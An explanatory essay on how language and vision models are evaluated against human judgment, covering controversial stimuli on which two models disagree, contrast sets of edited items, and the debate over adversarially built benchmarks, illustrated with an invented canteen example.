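An adversarial search against a single model needs a proxy for human judgment while it runs, and any mistakes in the proxy end up in the results. Searching for items on which two models disagree avoids this problem. If one model concludes that Maya prefers soup and another concludes that there is no way to tell, most people can't agree with both, so at least one model departs from the majority. The tester can wait until people have judged the story to find out which.

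Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial stimuli*, developed this method to find out which image-recognition models classify images as people do. Ordinary test images rarely show this because the models usually give the same answers.

### Making a controversial image

Golan and colleagues began with nine models that recognise handwritten digits. To make an image that model A takes for a 7 and model B takes for a 3, their program follows these steps:

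1. Start with an image of random noise.
2. Get each model's probability that the image contains a 7, and its probability that the image contains a 3.
3. Combine these probabilities into a score for how strongly the models disagree.
4. Work out which small changes to the pixels would raise the score, and make them.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the score stops rising.

The score is the smallest of four numbers:

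score = min { P_A(7), 1 − P_A(3), P_B(3), 1 − P_B(7) }

Suppose A gives the 7 a probability of 0.90 and the 3 a probability of 0.05, while B gives the 3 a probability of 0.80 and the 7 a probability of 0.30. The score is the smallest of four numbers: each model's probability for the digit it favours (0.90 and 0.80) and one minus its probability for the other digit (0.95 and 0.70). Here the score is 0.70, and to raise it the program has to lower B's probability for the 7. Because only the smallest number counts, high confidence in one model can't make up for uncertainty in the other. The researchers aimed for a score of at least 0.75.

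None of these steps uses a correct answer. Someone who makes an adversarial example usually has to assume the alteration is too small to change what people see. Here the program can change the image by any amount, because people will judge the final version.

The program sometimes finds nothing, for example because both models put the boundary between 3 and 7 in the same place. It also can't find errors that the two models share. If both models classify a scribble as a 7 and people see a 1, the models agree, so the score is low and the program moves on.

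Testing people on items where two models disagree can reveal cases where both models are wrong in different ways. Kriegeskorte gives an example in *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models*, an interview published by Columbia University's Zuckerman Institute, where he works. One model may classify an image as a 3 and another as a 7 when it looks like nothing at all to people. Testers will discover this only if they let people answer "neither".

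In the digit experiment, thirty people looked at 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary ones, and rated how likely each image was to contain each of the ten digits. Many of the models had learned only to sort images into classes. When the program made images on which two of these models disagreed, the images mostly looked meaningless to people, which counted against both models. The model that best predicted people's ratings had instead learned what images of each digit look like.

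On the ordinary digits, however, that model predicted people's ratings less well than the sorting models did. In a second experiment, with seven models, small photographs and 60 people, the best model overall was also not the best on ordinary photographs, so a model that is closest to people on strange items may not be closest on familiar ones.

### Faces that separate six networks

This method also works when people compare images instead of naming what they see. In *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli*, Golan, Guo and colleagues (2022) asked 90 people to judge how different two faces looked. In each trial, a person arranged six pairs of computer-generated faces along a line from "identical" to "maximally different". The researchers then checked how well six neural networks predicted the order. The networks had the same design but different training. For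 example, one had learned to identify people, another to classify objects, and another to work out a face's three-dimensional shape and surface colouring from a picture.

Each of three sets of face pairs went to a separate group of 30 people:

| How the researchers chose the pairs | Did one network predict people better than all the others? |
|---|---|
| At random | No |
| Systematically, from identical faces to very different ones | No |
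| To make the networks' predictions differ | Yes, the one trained to recover shape and colouring |

The winning network also came first on another controversial set. The systematic pairs were a sensible choice, so their failure to distinguish the networks is the more instructive one. People judged these pairs very consistently, and all six networks predicted their judgments almost as well as possible. A tester who used only those pairs could have concluded that all six networks judge faces much as people do.

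The winning network had an advantage because it had learned to reverse the same program that generated the test faces. *Human face perception reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (Guo, Schütt and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared the same six kinds of training on a wider range of faces, with 864 participants. On computer-generated faces seen from the front, the networks again did not differ significantly when tested with random pairs. They did differ on controversial pairs, but no single network won this time.

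A network trained to identify people in real photographs did best on photorealistic faces, and random pairs were enough to show this. Across all the faces, three networks tied for first, including the 2022 winner. The earlier result therefore depended partly on the kind of face, and varied, realistic items can sometimes distinguish models without a search for items on which they disagree.

Controversial pairs mostly widened differences that were already faintly visible with random pairs. When the faces were turned at various angles, the gap between two of the networks grew from 0.07 with random pairs to 0.31 with controversial ones, on a scale based on their correlation with people's rankings. Controversial pairs are therefore an efficient way to compare models, but the size of the gap is a poor guide to how the models differ on ordinary faces.

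### Four image models at chance

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) applied the method to four models trained to keep their answers when an image is slightly altered. Such training might also have made the models' category boundaries more like people's.

To get images that people could recognise, the researchers used a separate network that generates natural-looking images, rather than starting from noise and adjusting pixels. They searched for inputs to this network that would make two models disagree. In each round, the search tried 22 candidates and moved towards the better ones. It needed only the models' probabilities, not their internal workings, so it could also be used on a commercial model that reports probabilities.

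The result was 1,008 images that two models classified differently, for example one as a lion and the other as a race car. For each image, ten of the sixty participants chose between the two models' categories.

| Whose answers | Images | Agreement with individual people |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four models | Those made to divide it from another model | 48.6% to 51.3% |
| The majority of the other people | The same images | 85.0% to 86.8% |
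| Each of the four models | Those made to divide two other models | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| 17 other robust models, on average | All | 67.3% |
| Another person, on average | All | 81.3% |

The first row shows that none of the four models was clearly closer to people than the others. Their average had to be 50%, however good they were, because every human answer matched exactly one of the two models that disagreed on the image. But a single model could have scored much higher than the rest. When the researchers simulated people who judged images as one of the models did, that model scored between 85% and 88%. Unclear images don't explain why none did, since each model's agreement with people stayed near 50% even on images where all ten people gave the same answer.

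The 17 other models give a better idea of how far such models generally are from people, because nobody had chosen the images to make them fail. They agreed with people 14 percentage points less often than people agreed with one another. As the third row shows, a model looks considerably more human on images that divide other models, so controversial items made for older models may miss a new model's errors.

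### Sentences that divide language models

Of these experiments, the one in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (Golan, Siegelman and colleagues, 2022) is the closest to stories about Maya. The researchers showed 100 people pairs of eight-word sentences and asked which sentence they would be more likely to come across. For the same pairs, each of nine language models chose the sentence to which it gave the higher probability. The models ranged from one based on simple counts of two-word sequences to GPT-2 (2019).

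The nine models predicted people's choices about equally well on random pairs of sentences from Reddit. The researchers then searched the same kind of text for pairs on which two models disagreed. In one pair, GPT-2 favoured "Where is Vernon Roche when you need him" over "Rust is generally caused by salt and sand". ELECTRA favoured the sentence about rust, as did all ten people who saw the pair. Across all the selected pairs, GPT-2 still predicted people's choices better than every other model except RoBERTa, and the model based on two-word counts did worst.

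The researchers also wrote new sentences by replacing words one at a time to lower the probability under one model but not the other. "Luke has a ton of experience with winning" became "Nothing has a world of excitement and joys". GPT-2 gave the new sentence a much lower probability, but ELECTRA did not. These sentences separated the models further, and the weakest fell far below 50%.

These items exposed errors in the strong models too. People usually preferred the original sentence to the altered one, even when GPT-2 had given the altered one at least as high a probability. This happened even when the other model in the search was weak. A tester can therefore find a good model's errors without having an equally good model to compare it with.

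Golan and colleagues left errors shared by all nine models for future work. Their experiment is also about how likely a sentence is, not what a reader concludes about the people in it.

### Choosing from a pool, and who settles the disagreement

A tester can select controversial items from a large pool of existing texts instead of making them. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2024) did this in *Sample-Efficient Human Evaluation of Large Language Models via Maximum Discrepancy Competition*, using eight language models and 30,000 instructions in each of four areas, such as writing and mathematics. For each pair of models, they picked the ten instructions on which the two answers differed most. Eight models make 28 pairs, so 13 volunteers had to compare only 280 pairs of answers in each area.

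Choosing items only by how much the models disagree tends to produce similar items. In the writing area, four of the top ten instructions were about poetry. Feng and colleagues therefore penalized each candidate for its similarity to the instructions already chosen, and almost every instruction then set a different task.

Some later work uses a language model instead of people to settle the disagreements. In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) selected 450 items to compare ten reward models (models that predict which of two answers people would prefer). Claude Sonnet 4 decided which answer was better. The ranking differed substantially from a standard test's, and one model did much worse. But the ranking shows which reward models agree with Claude, and these may not be the ones that agree with people.

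Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, wrote requests that set two values against each other and looked for those that twelve models handled differently. Three models then judged whether answers from five OpenAI models followed OpenAI's published rules. They judged that all five answers broke the rules for 5.1% of the requests on which the five models disagreed strongly, compared with 1.1% of requests chosen at random. Testers can thus use disagreement to find items that every model gets wrong, provided the models go wrong in different ways. However, the judges agreed with each other only about 70% of the time, and they applied written rules rather than people's judgments.

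### Carrying the method over to behaviour

A brief search turns up no published study that has selected stories on which two models disagree about someone's intention, belief or preference and then put those stories to people. Nothing in the logic prevents it. Kriegeskorte says in the same interview that the method could apply to many processes besides vision. A tester could combine the steps that have worked for images and text:

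1. Choose two models that are likely to read behaviour differently.
2. Collect a pool of original stories with edited versions, including both deciding and neutral changes.
3. Ask both models the same question about every story, several times each.
4. Select the stories on which their conclusions differ most, limiting how many can be of the same kind.
5. Show the selected stories to people who have not seen the models' answers.

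Choosing from a pool is safer here than letting a program replace words freely. People can still judge how likely a sentence like the one about "excitement and joys" is, but their responses to a story that makes no sense don't show how they read behaviour.

The steps might work as follows for Maya's lunches, using invented figures. The possible answers are "Maya prefers soup" and "there is no way to tell". With only two answers, the score is high when the two models are confident in opposite ones.

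| Version | Model A: "prefers soup" | Model B: "prefers soup" | Score | People who answer "no way to tell" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curry also available | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.10 | Not asked |
| Only soup left | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 90% |
| Maya unaware of the curry | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.10 | Not asked |
| Manager's instruction | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 60% |
| Blue bowl | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.10 | Not asked |

The tester sends only two of the five stories to people. In the story where only soup is left, nearly everyone agrees with model A, which is good evidence that model B misreads the scene. In the story with the manager's instruction, model A gives the minority answer, but 40% of people give it too, so this story should count much less against A than the soup story does against B.

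With ten judges per story, testing the 100 stories on which the two models disagree most takes 1,000 human judgments, however many stories the tester started with. The larger the starting pool, the more judgments this saves compared with putting every story to people.

So far, the tester has chosen single stories, but choosing whole pairs is a better way to find out which detail divides the models. Luo and colleagues measure the gap between each reward model's scores for two answers, and choose the items for which this gap differs most between models. Applied to minimal pairs, their rule would compare how far each model's conclusion moves after the edit. When the curry runs out, A's probability falls by 0.85 and B's by 0.05, a difference of 0.80. For the manager's instruction, the falls are 0.15 and 0.65, a difference of 0.50. People then judge both versions, and the tester can see which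 model's shift is closer to theirs.

The method misses errors that the two models share. In the version where Maya does not know about the curry, both models wrongly infer that she prefers soup. Because they agree, the story gets a low score and the tester never shows it to people. Language models trained on much the same text may share many such errors.

One remedy is to replace one of the models with a program that works differently. A program based on the noisy-rational model, with a list of the dishes Maya knew about, would answer "no way to tell" and so disagree with both A and B. The program doesn't have to be right about people in general, because people still decide each case. But it can reveal only errors that involve facts its designer included.

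The tester can also show people a random sample of the stories on which the models agree. If both models misread 10% of these stories in the same way, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one misread story.

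## Scores on naturally collected cases compared with scores on edited ones

Models A and B might both score well on a random sample of Maya's lunches, but at least one of them will do badly on the stories on which their answers differ. Researchers have found similar gaps on many tests, and disagree about how much a low score on constructed items should count against a model.

### Ten tests from 2020

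Gardner and colleagues measured the gap on ten existing tests of language understanding. For each test, they took a model at or near the best of its time, trained it on the original examples, and scored it on original items, edited items and whole contrast sets. Here are four of the ten results:

| Task | Original items | Edited items | Whole sets correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a film review is positive | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
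| Answering yes-or-no questions about a passage | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% |
| Deciding whether a sentence is true of two pictures | 76.4% | 61.1% | 30.1% |
| Answering questions that need counting or arithmetic | 79.9% | 54.2% | 39.0% |

In the last row, the first two scores include partial credit. Scores fell on all ten tests, by 4.6 to 25.7 points, and the models got 8.0% to 78.8% of whole sets right.

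The yes-or-no sets averaged almost five edited items each. If the model's mistakes had been independent, it would have got about 17% of the sets completely right. It got 59% of them completely right, so its mistakes were concentrated in a minority of the sets.

People found the edited film reviews about as easy as the originals, so harder items can't explain the model's drop of 9.6 points.

Patterns in the original items help explain the gap. In the arithmetic test, "2" was the most common answer to questions beginning "how many", and the answers to questions about which event came first usually followed the order of the passage. A random sample from the same source contains the same patterns, so a model can score well by learning them. On most days in the canteen, Ben's assumption that both dishes are available works for the same reason.

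### The gap in models from 2025 and 2026

Recent models' scores on these ten tests are hard to find, but newer tests show that the gap remains. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) edited 30 well-known riddles to remove the trick. In one of the original riddles, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The answer is that Friday is his horse. In the edited version he rides out on Monday, and the answer is that three days have passed.

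Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 84.9% on the real riddles and 50.7% on the edited ones. The 100 human participants averaged 50.5% on the real riddles and 80.5% on the edited ones. Every model did worse on the edited versions, though Gemini 3.1 Pro's score dropped much less than Claude Opus 4.6's. The models answered without extended reasoning, and using it might have improved their scores.

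Part of this gap comes from memory. When the researchers gave the models the first 40% of a riddle, some could recite much of the rest. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the edited version. Famous riddles are therefore a poor substitute for a random sample of everyday cases, and the size of this gap is weak evidence of how models would read a stranger's everyday behaviour. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in eleven models, which were almost perfect on 25 well-known logic puzzles but did worse than people on 149 edited versions.

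The two kinds of score can move in opposite directions as a model learns. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) tracked accuracy on 345 logic puzzles during training. Accuracy rose from 79% to 97% when an edit left the answer unchanged, but fell from 63% to 21% when an edit to the same puzzle changed the answer.

Edited pictures cause similar failures. In *VisualFLIP* (2026), several smaller models and models that use image tools got both pictures right in fewer than 6% of 687 pairs. When these models saw the original and then the edited picture in one conversation, they kept their first answer 76% to 94% of the time.

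A perfect score on edited items can also be misleading. In *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026), a leading model correctly labelled every item in a contrast set about misogynistic language in mixed Hindi and English, but it had written the items itself, so they probably contained few distinctions it would miss.

### Verdicts that change when they should not

In most of these tests, models failed by keeping an answer that should have changed. Two studies from 2026 examined the opposite failure, in which a model changes a moral judgment without good reason.

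van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B judged whether the fault lay with the writer, the other person, everyone or no one, or whether they needed more information. Another model then edited the posts without changing the underlying conflict. Two reviewers checked 100 of the edits and agreed that all of them preserved it.

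| Change to the post | Example | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | The model judges the same post again | 8.3% |
| Surface wording | The weather is different | 7.5% |
| Added social pressure | The writer says that friends took their side | 10.8% |
| Point of view | An outsider tells the story | 24.3% |

Surface edits changed the models' verdicts no more often than repeating the question did. Changing the point of view had a much larger effect, though some of it may have come from the instructions, which the researchers adapted to each format. Asking for an explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts on unedited posts, and moving the same instructions to a separate system message changed 22.5%. A tester who compares two versions of a story therefore has to keep the instructions and answer format the same.

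Social pressure sometimes had the opposite of its intended effect. In one post, a man asks whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, since caffeine tends to make her anxious. When the edited post replaced his question with a statement that he had done nothing wrong, three of the four models switched from blaming no one to blaming him.

Some of these changes could be reasonable. In one edit, the writer admits to having reacted this way before, which is evidence about the writer and not just pressure. People might also trust an outsider's account more than one from someone defending their own behaviour. The researchers collected no human verdicts on the edited posts, so the 24.3% measures how unstable the models were but not how far they departed from people.

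Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tested whether models can tell good advice from bad. They gave nine models, the strongest of which was GPT-4o, questions with two possible answers. Before some questions, they added a note saying, without giving a reason, that experts or most other people favoured one answer. The note was helpful if it favoured the answer scored as correct and misleading if it favoured the other.

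| Type of question | Wrong answers corrected after a helpful note | Right answers abandoned after a misleading note |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 40.2% | 31.8% |
| Moral | 36.8% | 37.1% |

Kim and Flanigan conclude that models are selective about factual advice but follow moral advice whether it is right or wrong. But the moral result has a simpler explanation. Before seeing any note, the models got 50.3% of the moral questions right, about what they would get by guessing. If a model's first answers are unrelated to the official ones, notes that contradict its "right" answers should change its answer as often as notes that contradict its "wrong" ones.

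Kim and Flanigan repeated the analysis on questions where at least seven of the nine models had given the same first answer, and again found nearly equal rates. But their counts imply that these first answers matched the official ones only 51% of the time. When models mostly agree with each other but match the official answers no better than chance, the problem may lie in the official answers or the rewritten questions. The experiment shows that unexplained endorsements often change models' moral answers, but it is weak evidence that models can't tell good moral advice from bad.

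Neither study tested whether a verdict changes when it should. A model that always blamed the other person would seem perfectly stable in the Reddit study.

### How one model can score 97% and 40%

A random sample of real cases estimates how often a model errs in use, while edited pairs help show which rule it follows. Suppose a model always reads Maya's lunches correctly when both dishes are available, but gets only 40% of them right when one dish has run out. If one dish has run out at 5% of lunches, the model's accuracy on a random sample will be about:

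0.95 × 100% + 0.05 × 40% = 97%

Now suppose the tester builds constraint contrasts, each pairing a constrained version with an unconstrained one. The model gets every unconstrained version right and 40% of the constrained ones, so its pair accuracy is 40%. This score and the earlier one both describe the model accurately.

If the tester knows how common constrained cases are, she can use the edited items to predict accuracy in other places. Let q be the share of cases in which the person had no real alternative. Then:

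accuracy in use = (1 − q) × accuracy on free choices + q × accuracy on constrained choices

| Setting | Share of constrained choices | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Canteen that rarely runs out | 1% | 99.4% |
| Maya's canteen | 5% | 97% |
| Canteen near closing time | 30% | 82% |
| Hospital ward with a set menu | 90% | 46% |

As with Ben, a good score in the canteen does not carry over to the ward. But a developer who knew only the 40% might have rejected a model that works well enough in the canteen.

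The same method works with several kinds of case. Here is an invented example for a workplace assistant:

| Kind of case | Share of cases | Accuracy on this kind | Errors per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 90% | 99% | 9 |
| No alternative | 5% | 40% | 30 |
| Order or threat | 4% | 60% | 16 |
| Unaware of the alternative | 1% | 70% | 3 |

The assistant makes 58 errors per 1,000 cases, so its accuracy is 94.2%. Missing alternatives cause about half the errors, so they are the first thing for the developer to work on. If errors about orders and threats do more harm, for example by leading the assistant to blame an employee for obeying a manager, the developer can give them extra weight.

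The calculation uses accuracy on each kind of item rather than pair accuracy, because a pair also fails when the model misreads the free choice. People have to estimate the share of each kind from real cases, but they can do this without testing any model. If they check 400 random lunches and find that one dish had run out at 20 of them, the true share is probably between 3% and 8%, which would put the canteen model's accuracy between 95% and 98%.

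The edited cases should also resemble real ones, which is harder to achieve. People often describe real constraints with phrases such as "had to settle for", and a model may rely on them. A careful editor removes these phrases, so the model's accuracy on the edited cases would then be lower than its accuracy in use. Real constraints can also be harder to spot than edited ones, because the text may not mention, for example, that the curry had run out. A tester can check for these differences by collecting some real cases with constraints and comparing the model's accuracy on them with its accuracy on the edited ones.

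If nearly all the court cases in a collection end in conviction, a model can score highly by always predicting "guilty". *PROSE* (2026) describes how to expose this bias by rewriting a guilty case to remove one element of the offence, which makes the defendant innocent. If the defendant committed the offence several times, the edit has to cover every occasion, because otherwise the defendant would still be guilty.

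### The case against tests that are built to be hard

In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) object to tests made up of items that an existing model gets wrong. A new model can outscore the old one on such a test just by making different mistakes, even if it is no better overall. Suppose the old model misreads 100 stories and the new one misreads 100 others. On a test built from the old model's errors, the old model scores 0% and the new one 100%, although both make the same number of mistakes. These tests also leave out skills that the old model has mastered, so they would not show that a new model had lost them.

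Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, adds that the score means very little. If a model makes some mistakes, anyone can build a test on which it scores zero. The same is true of a careful person, who will sometimes disagree with the majority. Bowman worries that researchers cite such scores as if they showed what models in general can't do, and calls this underclaiming. Underclaiming makes researchers less credible when they warn about real harms, and leaves society less prepared for more capable systems.

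Researchers also cite old failures as evidence about current models. Bowman gives the example of a 2017 experiment in which an added sentence cut a reading system's score from 81 to 39. By 2019, a newer system scored 69 on the same altered passages, but researchers continued to cite the 2017 result.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, used each of 18 models in turn to filter out the easy items from four tests, then scored all the models on what was left. On one test of whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, and guessing would give about 33%. The models' ranking changed depending on which model was used to filter, and a model usually fell several places when the filter was based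 on that model. On the two tests with individual human labels, filtering also tended to keep items that people disagreed on.

The strongest of these objections apply to tests whose cases were chosen because a model failed them. Gardner and colleagues kept models out of the editing for this reason, and Bowman and Dahl call contrast sets a promising way to improve ordinary tests. If an editor removes the curry without knowing how any model will respond, the edit doesn't guarantee that a model will fail.

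Contrast sets can still overrepresent what their editors find interesting. Bowman and Dahl warn that experts who write test items tend to concentrate on the phenomena they already study. An editor interested in coercion might write 50 stories about threats and two about sold-out dishes, and the overall score would then mostly measure how well the AI reads threats. Reporting a separate score for each kind of change, and weighting it by how often that change occurs in practice, largely solves this for the kinds of change the editor thought of.

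Random samples have a weakness too, because detecting further improvement takes more items as models get better. Bowman and Dahl point out that detecting a rise in accuracy from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many items as detecting a rise from 80% to 81%. In Maya's canteen, a new version of the model that gets 60% of constrained lunches right instead of 40% would raise accuracy on random lunches only from 97% to 98%. For each version of the model, a tester would need about 3,800 random lunches to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, but only about 95 constrained ones.

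Phang and colleagues also do not reject tests built from failures. They suggest combining several models as filters and scoring disputed items against the full range of human answers. Bowman and Dahl propose a competition in which people try to find valid items that each of several models gets wrong. The models are then compared by how hard those items are to find. If testers need 20 attempts to find a story that one model misreads and 200 to find one that another misreads, the difference helps compare the models even though both score zero on the stories found.

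To prevent underclaiming, Bowman asks anyone who reports a failure to state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best current ones, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a similar model. The model that failed on Ullman's edited stories about the bag of popcorn was GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models, and Ullman wrote the edits to expose its weaknesses. The failures are still good evidence about GPT-3.5, but a tester who wants to know how a current model interprets the transparent-bag story has to run the test again.
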